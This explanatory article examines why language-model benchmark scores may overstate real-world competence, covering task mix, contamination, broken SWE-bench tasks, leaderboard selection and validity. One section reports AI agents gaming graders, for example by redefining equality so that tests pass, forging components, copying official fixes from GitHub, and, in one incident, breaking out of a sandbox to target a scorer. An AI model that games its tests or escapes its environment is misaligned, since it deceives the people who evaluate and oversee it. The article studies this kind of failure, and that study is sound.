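# Why benchmark scores of large language models may not carry over to real-world use, and why they lead people to overestimate general competence

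## From a benchmark score to a decision to deploy

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI models. A typical benchmark for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is much like a school exam. It has hundreds or thousands of questions and an answer key, and the model's score is the percentage it gets right.

Benchmarks have steered AI research for decades. In 1987, a speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods. The result contributed to a long funding shortage, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The shortage ended after 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures.

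Benchmark scores are now also used outside research, in marketing and law, according to Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues' *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). The EU's AI Act, for instance, gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Institutions also rank and filter models by score when they buy or invest, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that automated benchmarks are useful for organisations short of time or expertise, but that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

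Benchmarks usually don't measure what a buyer wants to know. Deployment means using a model on real tasks, where its output has consequences. In autonomous use, the most demanding kind of deployment, no person checks each action before it takes effect. A benchmark score supports a decision to deploy only to the extent that performance carries over to the real tasks the benchmark stands in for, which is called transfer.

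### How a benchmark run works

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025. In one question, the model must give the number of paired tendons that a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model is scored on the benchmark's 2,500 questions. The evaluator gives the model a standing instruction, or system prompt, to answer each question with an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second language model serves as the grader, the general name for whatever decides if an answer counts as right. The grader receives the question, the reply and the correct answer, with instructions not to solve the problem itself and to judge only whether the two answers match. It extracts the answer from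 the reply and returns a yes or a no. The score is the percentage of questions that get a yes. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% when the benchmark came out. Phan and colleagues expected scores to climb fast, and they have.

The explanation doesn't count toward the score here, so a model that reaches the right number through incorrect reasoning about anatomy gets the same mark as one that understands the bird's anatomy.

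Other benchmarks test agents by giving them tasks instead of questions. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, such as editing files or browsing the web. Software called a scaffold supplies the tools and carries out the model's actions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the agent changes a project's code and a test program then runs the result. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that switching the scaffold alone changes scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

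Plain question sets leave less room for this, but they still leave some. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. Four popular code libraries for running it each word the instructions differently, and their default settings for the randomness of the model's output also differ. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on one model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that spread could be due to chance, which is a reason to distrust small differences between models on a leaderboard.

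A benchmark score measures a model in a particular setup, which may differ from the product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the ordinary chat window and through the API, the channel that programs use to send requests to a model and that evaluators usually use to run benchmarks. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, so scores published from API tests would, on average, slightly overstate the accuracy that chat users get. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as the one between two successive versions of the model, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The companies do not disclose exactly which model version answers in the chat window, so the cause may be the model or the software around it.

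### From 86% to an unsupervised job

Suppose a model scores 86% on a benchmark of insurance claims, and an insurer wants it to settle claims with nobody checking. To get from the number to the decision, the insurer has to accept six things:

1. The score is sound. The model did not meet the questions in its training data, the answer key is right, and nothing broke during the run.
2. The score reflects the ability in the benchmark's name, a property that researchers call construct validity. A test of "claims reasoning" might mostly reward recall of standard policy wording.
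3. Success on the test means acceptable work. A correct verdict on a claim still needs a letter that the insurer could send.
4. Average success means dependability. A model can score 86% over a whole exam and still decide the same claim differently on two different days.
5. The result holds when people use the system. Customers leave out facts that exam questions supply, and staff may stop reading what they approve.
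6. Competence extends to related tasks. An insurer that has watched motor claims go well may hand over liability claims too.

Each of these six steps can fail while the other five hold, and fixing one does not fix the others. If the benchmark's makers keep its questions secret, for example, the score becomes more reliable, but the insurer learns nothing more about letters or customers. Small doubts also add up. An insurer who is 90% sure of each step, and who treats the six as independent, should be only about 53% sure of the conclusion (0.9 to the sixth power). In practice the doubts overlap, so the exact figure means little, but the conclusion can still be much less certain than any single step.

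How much of the chain from benchmark score to deployment must hold depends on the use. Someone who asks a model for a first draft and reads every line can tolerate poor average performance and no dependability, but autonomous use requires every step to hold.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists two of the steps among common mistakes: inferring broad competence in an occupation from a narrow benchmark, and inferring fitness for high-stakes deployment from average accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the overall result, which is that AI systems often perform impressively in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) gathers 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds the same pattern recurring.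 Such a collection can establish that the gap exists in several fields, but not how likely a particular deployment is to disappoint.

At the third step, a model can score respectably without producing usable work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, and graded the output by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but they would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. Test performance does sometimes carry over to the job. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because a model now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work.

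In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2024) observes that when an AI system performs a task, people immediately estimate its general competence in areas that seem related, and usually greatly overestimate it. He argues that they credit the system with the competence they would expect of a person who did the same thing.

### One model, two mixes of work

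A model's benchmark score may not match its performance in real use simply because the mix of tasks is different. This can happen even when the test is sound and the model does each type of task exactly as well in real use as it did on the benchmark.

Sort the tasks into types. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the model's success rate on each type, and w₁, w₂ and so on the share of each type in the benchmark. The score is then a weighted average:

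score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Deployment has the same success rates and other weights, v₁ to vₙ:

success at work = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

Suppose the insurance model succeeds on 95% of routine claims and 50% of unusual ones. The benchmark contains 80% routine claims and 20% unusual ones, so the model scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. An older automatic system already handles the insurer's simple claims, so the claims left for the model are 40% routine and 60% unusual. Its success rate at work is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%. The same model's error rate is more than twice as high at work (32%) as on the benchmark (14%) because more of the claims are unusual.

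With two types of task, the loss equals the increase in the share of unusual tasks multiplied by the difference between the two success rates, which here is 0.4 × 45 = 18 points. The loss is zero if the mix of tasks stays the same or if the model is equally good at both types. Language models are rarely equally good at everything. Bengio and colleagues call their abilities "jagged" because a system may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

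The score by itself does not reveal how jagged a model is. Four imaginary models could all report 86% on the insurance benchmark:

| Success on routine claims | Success on unusual claims | Score (80/20 mix) | Success at work (40/60 mix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 95% | 50% | 86% | 68% |
| 100% | 30% | 86% | 58% |
| 82.5% | 100% | 86% | 93% |

A steady model that scored only 80% on everything would serve this insurer better than the second or third of these.

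Such reversals occur in real results. On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues measured 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 7.8% for o1. But o3-mini scored lower than o1 on the humanities questions (5.2% against 8.8%) and in chemistry (9.0% against 10.0%). The smaller model, o3-mini, led overall largely because of mathematics, which the benchmark deliberately emphasises. Chance affects percentages this low, and both models are long out of date, but a historian who chose between them by overall score would probably have chosen the wrong one.

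Careful statistical analysis of the score does not solve this problem. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the model's success on the benchmark's particular questions, from generalized accuracy, its success across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error, so some pairs of models that differ clearly in benchmark accuracy do not differ clearly in generalized accuracy. But "similar questions" still means questions in roughly the benchmark's mix, and the insurer's claims come from a different population.

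A benchmark score gives no information about the kinds of work the benchmark leaves out. Humanity's Last Exam excludes open-ended questions because a grader could not mark them reliably, and Phan and colleagues warn that a high score alone would not suggest an ability to do autonomous research. Such omissions are common. Jobs include many long tasks that are hard to grade, but Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes the usual benchmark tasks as text-only, short, easy to grade, and better suited to human experts than to the AI of the day.

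The formula also optimistically assumes that the model's success rate on each type of task is the same at work as on the benchmark. If the rates at work are q₁ to qₙ instead, the gap between the benchmark score and the overall success rate at work has two parts. One comes from the new mix of tasks, and the other from the difference between p and q within each type, which arises from messier inputs, stricter standards and actual users. An evaluator can correct for the mix by counting the incoming tasks of each type and scoring the model separately on each type. Measuring the differences within a type requires a trial on the real work.

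### When the test understates the model

The difference between p and q can favour the model, because a benchmark run is often a poorer working environment than an office. Phan and colleagues tested models without tools, so a model that would normally run a calculation in code could not. Technical faults also lower scores. Epoch AI found that some of the companies that host models return errors or cut answers short, and it counted each such error as a wrong answer in its comparison of hosts. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API implementation and the standard one on tau-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model simulates the user.

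Real use may also allow retries. If a model succeeds on unusual claims half the time, and a check catches every failure and sends the claim back, then at least one of three independent attempts would succeed in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of cases. On routine claims, at least one would almost always succeed. With the insurer's difficult mix of 40% routine and 60% unusual claims, the model would succeed on about 92% of claims overall, above the 86% it scored on the easier benchmark.

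That is a best case, because a model's repeated attempts tend to go wrong in the same way. It also depends entirely on being able to tell when an attempt has failed. Software developers can tell when a program visibly crashes, and a person who reads each draft can catch mistakes. But a wrongly refused insurance claim looks much like a rightly refused one, and if nobody reads the refusal before it goes out, there is no second attempt.

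## Leaked questions, faulty tasks and training to the test

The insurer's first assumption was that the 86% was accurate. Leaked answers and faulty tasks can make that figure wrong even as a measure of how well the model does the benchmark's own tasks. Developers also compete on these scores and can raise them without improving the model much.

### How answers reach a model

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train models on web text and people post benchmarks on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* describes several routes. A developer may deliberately add test items to raise a score. More ordinarily, a web crawl may collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions. A developer may also fine-tune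 a model, or train it further on selected examples, using question sets that resemble the benchmark. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text, and found contamination in 27.7% of the entries of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers have used on nearly every recent model. Even benchmarks with restricted access can enter training data through copies or through training on another model's output, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026).

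Keeping test questions secret solves only part of the problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways answers can reach a model, and a private test set prevents one of them. If the insurer writes its own test claims and shows them to nobody, the claims themselves can't leak. But if it based them on published court cases, the model may have read those cases. If a question asks how a dispute will end, the dispute may have ended before the model's training did. The claims may also follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can answer from the pattern. Finally, a model with web access may look the answer up during the test. Whether it can do so depends on how each user runs the test, so the benchmark's makers can't rule it out for everyone.

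### What leaked answers add to a score

Let c be the share of tasks whose answers the model recalls, and p its true success rate, on tasks it has to work out. If recall always produces a pass, then

observed = c + (1 − c)p

A model that recalls the answers to 30% of a benchmark's tasks and succeeds on half of the others scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, or 65%. On new tasks of the same kind, a buyer would see it succeed only 50% of the time.

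If a model recalls the answers to a share c of the tasks, and its true success rate is p, recall raises its score by c(1 − p), because it only helps on tasks the model would otherwise have failed. With 30% of the answers recalled, a model whose true rate is 90% scores 93%, a gain of three percentage points, while a model whose true rate is 50% gains fifteen.

Leaked answers can raise a model's benchmark scores with far less training data than it would otherwise need. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. A model whose slightly smaller training set included three copies of those benchmarks averaged 53.3%. Using 80 times as much clean data raised the average to 61.2%, so the leak produced more than half the gain that the extra data did.

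But models do not always recall leaked answers. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated which of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified a model had probably seen in training. They tested whether the model had learned a project's code, then checked whether the human repair was still in that code at the model's training cutoff. For the top leaderboard entry in late 2025, 326 tasks counted as leaked, but removing them lowered its score only from 78.8% to 74.7%.

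Even that drop probably overstates the effect, because the remaining tasks were harder. An engineer would need one to four hours for 14% of them, compared with 8% of the full set. Weighting the clean results by the full benchmark's mix of task lengths gives about 77.6%, roughly one point below the reported score. This estimate is rough because the clean set is small.

Wu and colleagues found that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for 2023 models to 5.2% for 2025 models. They attribute this to better generalisation, which in the formula means a higher p, leaving less for recall to add.

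### How evaluators detect contamination

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders mostly look for its effects on scores. The most informative method is to write fresh tasks that match the old ones in kind and difficulty. The score on the fresh tasks estimates p, which gives c = (observed − p)/(1 − p), or (0.65 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.3 in the example above. Matching the tasks is the difficult part, because a slightly harder fresh set produces the same drop in score as a leak.

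Rewording old tasks takes less work than writing new ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text containing a known number of copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at around a hundred the scores jumped. When they changed the wording or the numbers in the problems, the whole gain disappeared.

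A large drop on reworded tasks is good evidence of memorised answers, but a small drop doesn't rule out leaked training data, because a fact the model has learnt still applies when the task is reworded. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned paired copies of two larger models, with the fact that decided each task included in one copy's training data and left out of the other's. Exposure to the fact raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original tasks, and by 2.8 to 10.3 after Singh reworded or restructured them.

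Evaluators can also ask models for the answers. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks over 15 turns, varying its approach. All three reproduced details of some original repairs. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the repair with the exact line numbers. Such recall proves exposure but doesn't give a value for c.

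### OpenAI's two audits

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug report in a public Python project. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and the grader runs the tests that the project's developers wrote for their fix. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having experienced engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and keeping 500.

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One test imports a function named "get_annotation", which does not appear in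 the description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests check that three bugs have been fixed. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a model often failed, where one would expect more faults. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not cover 362 of the 500. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had put the faulty share at 5% to 10% after checking 40 of the tasks that five leading systems had all failed. If all 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect model would score 83.6%, not much above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

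GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that isn't in the task description, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A model that has seen the original fix can therefore pass a faulty task that a more capable model may fail without having seen it.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from more varied projects. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and published the result in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final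 judgement, flagging 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and flagged 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit sorted the faults into four main kinds, and they don't all push the score the same way:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
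| Overly strict tests | The tests demand one particular implementation that the task doesn't specify | Lowers it: correct work fails |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests require something that the task leaves out and that nobody could reasonably infer | Lowers it: correct work fails |
| Misleading instructions | The task points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Lowers it: work that follows the instructions fails |
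| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature | Raises it: incomplete work passes |

### What a score of 80.3% implies

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means about 587 passes. By the pipeline's count, 531 tasks were intact, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks were intact, which raises the minimum to 105.

Low-coverage tests can explain some of these passes. The pipeline flagged about 30 tasks for low coverage, and the engineers flagged about 69. Even if the model passed all of them, about 26 or 36 passes remain, depending on whose count is used, on tasks whose faults should make correct solutions fail. The model may have guessed an unstated requirement or memorized the original fix, or some faults may be milder than the reviewers thought.

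Copying is another explanation, and there is direct evidence for it. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the official repair word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of those tasks. The other 114 passes, almost 16% of the benchmark, had depended on copying.

Most of these researchers work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, and their review was harsher than OpenAI's. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, though nearly half of those changes concerned only the grading set-up. On the remaining 642 tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 5, scores 99.4%. Much of the improvement comes from the repairs. Dan and colleagues looked closely at 27 tasks with corrected instructions. Every system they tested had failed 18 of them before the correction, and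 all the leading systems now solve 15. The faulty benchmark therefore probably understated how well the strongest models do this kind of task. The new rules prevent an agent from looking up a solution during the test, but a model may still reproduce one from its training data.

### Competition for scores

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) apply the law's four forms to benchmarks. In the regressional form, choosing the model with the highest score partly selects for luck. In the extremal form, a link between score and ability that holds for ordinary models breaks down at very high scores. In the causal form, a developer raises the score without improving the ability, for example by drilling the model on the answer format. In the adversarial form,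 someone who benefits from the score exploits its weaknesses. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a suspicious score alone isn't enough to tell which form is involved.

Even honest researchers tend to keep the methods that do well on a popular benchmark, so over the years the surviving methods come to suit that benchmark in particular. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls this effectively a form of contamination, even though it can happen without any test questions entering the training data. Commercial incentives add to the pressure to score well. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that AI companies treat benchmarks as marketing, because their valuations go up when they report good scores and don't come down when academics question the results.

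Selective reporting is the easiest case to quantify. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that rates models by having visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard let a few companies test many private variants of a model and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To measure how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

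Each of those ratings had a margin of error of about ±21 points, or a standard error of about 11. A company that enters identical copies of a model and keeps the best rating will overstate the model by an average of about 6 points with two copies and about 22 with 27. Real variants differ in quality, so the top-rated one is also likely to be a somewhat better model, and only the part of its rating due to luck is an overstatement. This argument follows from picking the highest of several noisy measurements, so it doesn't depend on the good faith of the researchers, several of whom work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

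### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also satisfy the grader without doing the task. Reiter describes ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with tests that no program can pass without cheating. For example, one test might require a function to return 4 for a certain input, while another requires 5 for the same input. GPT-5 cheated most often, in 76% of cases. One trick was to redefine "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

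The original SWE-Bench Pro was also open to this, because it ran the tests in the same workspace where the agent had just been working. Dan and colleagues showed that a script that repairs nothing and only replaces the Python program with one that prints "PASSED" would get full marks. A few of the agents they tested did something less blatant, forging a software component when they couldn't download it. Their work passed in their own workspace but failed on a clean copy. This happened on only a handful of the 642 tasks.

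Angulo and colleagues distinguish forging a component, which changes what the grader does with an agent's work, from finding the official repair online, which changes what the agent knows. Cutting off the internet prevents most lookups but does not prevent forgery, which calls for a better grader.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a cyber-security benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and into outside systems. OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that they had targeted the scorer. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, and a single incident can't show how common such behaviour is.

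### When practice is legitimate

Training to the test often improves the tested skill. A developer who trains a model on thousands of bug repairs will probably make it better at repairing bugs, which benefits buyers who need bugs repaired. How far the gain extends matters, and evaluators can measure it. Recalled answers raise scores only on the leaked tasks. A real gain in the tested skill also raises scores on new tasks of the same kind, and a gain in some broader ability should raise scores on related benchmarks too.

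Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that training on disguised benchmark questions raised scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark, but mostly not on other tests. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, on disguised versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had never seen. It didn't rise on a separate set of detective puzzles, but this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance there.

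Such training can happen by accident. In Olmo 3's training data, the researchers found equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a harder set from programming contests. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. They estimated that equivalents make up about 4 in 10,000 training examples. At that rate, scores on unseen MuSR puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points.

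No rule against cheating covers training to the test, and fresh questions from the same benchmark wouldn't reveal it. The insurer gets the full benefit of such training if its claims closely resemble the benchmark's, but a buyer who takes the score as a measure of general reasoning doesn't get that full benefit.

Familiarity also distorts comparisons between models, since some have had more of this practice than others. One remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two mathematics benchmarks ranked the same models quite differently at first, but that the rankings agreed much better once the models had been given the same practice.

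### Whether the order of models survives

A defender of benchmarks can accept most of this and reply that buyers mainly want to know which model is better. Models often rank in much the same order on clean tests. *GreekMMLU* (2026), an exam in Greek, found correlations above 0.98 between models' scores on its public and private questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), rewording the questions lowered accuracy but largely preserved the ranking. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that the upward trend on SWE-bench Verified is real, because the highest-scoring models lost the least when the leaked tasks were removed.

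Under the contamination formula, if two models recall the same share c of the answers, the difference between their scores shrinks to (1 − c) times its true size, but the better model stays ahead. If they recall different shares, the weaker model can score higher. For example, a model with a true success rate of 50% that recalls half the answers scores 75%, while a model with a true success rate of 70% that recalls none scores 70%.

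OpenAI responded to its audits by calling for new benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) offers 100 such tasks. The paper also reports that the strongest agents already score close together at the top of earlier benchmarks of this type, so the order in which they rank may mean little.

Scores can also fall on fresh tasks without changing the models' order. If every model loses 15 points, the old and new scores correlate perfectly. The insurer has still picked the best model available, but it will get 71% instead of the 86% it planned for.

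## What benchmark scores measure and what they predict

Suppose the insurer's 86% score passes every check for leaked questions and faulty tasks, and the model really can answer 86% of the benchmark's questions. The insurer still has to find out whether the questions measure claims reasoning, as the benchmark's makers say, and whether a model that does well on them will do well on anything else.

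### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists use the word "construct" for a trait that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or openness to experience. A tester can measure a person's height with a tape, but has to infer intelligence from what the person does. Since the 1950s, psychologists have been concerned with construct validity, which is how well a test measures the trait it is meant to measure.

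Content validity means that a test covers all the important aspects of the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score is weak evidence of how well it does arithmetic on large numbers.

Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability give consistent results. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates this with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that does better than most on one should do better than most on the other.

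A test has discriminant validity if its scores correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities than with scores on tests of the same ability. If MATH scores correlated as strongly with history trivia scores as with FrontierMath scores, evaluators couldn't say that either math benchmark measured mathematics in particular, because both might measure a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

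Predictive validity means that the score forecasts some later result. For the insurer, this would mean that models with higher scores go on to settle more real claims correctly. Establishing this requires recording how the claims turned out.

An insurer could use a vocabulary quiz to choose a model for settling claims if quiz scores reliably predicted how well models do that work, whatever the reason. But the prediction can fail when the work changes if it depends on something other than the ability to settle claims. For example, a model that has learnt standard policy wording may do well until the insurer rewrites its policies.

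### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* reviewed benchmarks from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences to find out how carefully researchers deal with these matters. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers, published between 2018 and 2024, to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, cut those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445. For each, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

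Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure. But nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% chose some of their tasks by convenience sampling, which means using whatever datasets are easy to get, and 12.3% chose all of them that way. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the 27% includes the 12.3%.) Only about half (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

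Only 16.0% used statistical tests or gave margins of error when they compared models. On a benchmark with 200 questions, two equally good models that get about 80% right would often score four points apart by chance.

The paper makes eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should:

1. define the ability, and measure its components separately;
2. keep other skills from affecting the score;
3. choose tasks that represent the whole range;
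4. state the drawbacks of any reused data;
5. prepare for contamination;
6. compare models with proper statistics;
7. analyse the errors models make;
8. explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation for passing data between programs. A model that gives the right answer but misplaces a bracket gets no credit, so its score partly measures formatting. The paper suggests testing formatting separately and allowing retries.

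These figures cover academic benchmarks up to 2024, so they leave out most of the newer company-built benchmarks that now dominate product announcements. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat subjective. When two of them coded the same paper, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark may still be valid even if its makers never justified it, so the review is stronger evidence that little is known about these tests than that they are bad.

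The paper examines one benchmark, GSM8K, in full. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems, which its makers presented as a test of informal reasoning. The reviewers judged it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but they were more doubtful about treating its scores as a measure of general logical reasoning, as many people had done.

### GSM-Symbolic and its rerun

Researchers at Apple tested that broader reading in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in the blanks 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question exam, which they gave to 25 models. Someone who understands a problem should also be able to solve it with different numbers.

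The models' scores varied from version to version. The best and worst results for one small model, Gemma2-9B, were more than 12 percentage points apart. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range, which may be a sign of contamination. The average drop was negligible for GPT-4o, the strongest general model of the time, and larger for several small models.

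In a second experiment, the researchers added to each problem a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by up to 65%, a much bigger effect than in the first experiment. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

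If that were right, models could pass GSM8K without the ability people took it to measure. But the results have other possible explanations, including chance, which can account for much of the variation between versions. If a model had an 80% probability of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 exams of 100 questions each would typically differ by about 18 points.

A different problem with the extra clauses is that some may make the question ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its altered problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses for 945 questions. On all 945, accuracy dropped about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses and found only 117 that were clearly irrelevant. For example, it kept a clause about a discount on orders larger than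 the one in the question, but removed one saying that the goods "were on sale for €12 each" last month, which leaves a reader with two prices to choose from. On the 117 questions with clearly irrelevant clauses, accuracy fell by at most two points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o is the most informative case because it was in both studies. Its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% in the original study, but the drop disappeared in the rerun. The rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so the questions, rather than progress in AI, must explain the different result.

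The rerun doesn't fully rule out a weakness in the models. Its filter probably removed the most distracting clauses along with the ambiguous ones, and a second auditing model would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, although the drop disappeared with either selection. The kiwi problem also isn't very ambiguous, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. But the rerun does show that a large drop doesn't prove that a model isn't reasoning. A drop on altered questions is evidence against a benchmark only if the altered questions are clear and no harder for someone who has the ability being tested.

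### Tests in unfamiliar languages

Difficulty is the main complication in a newer test of the same kind. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and in esoteric ones, which programmers invent as a joke or a challenge. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and up to five rounds of feedback from running the code.

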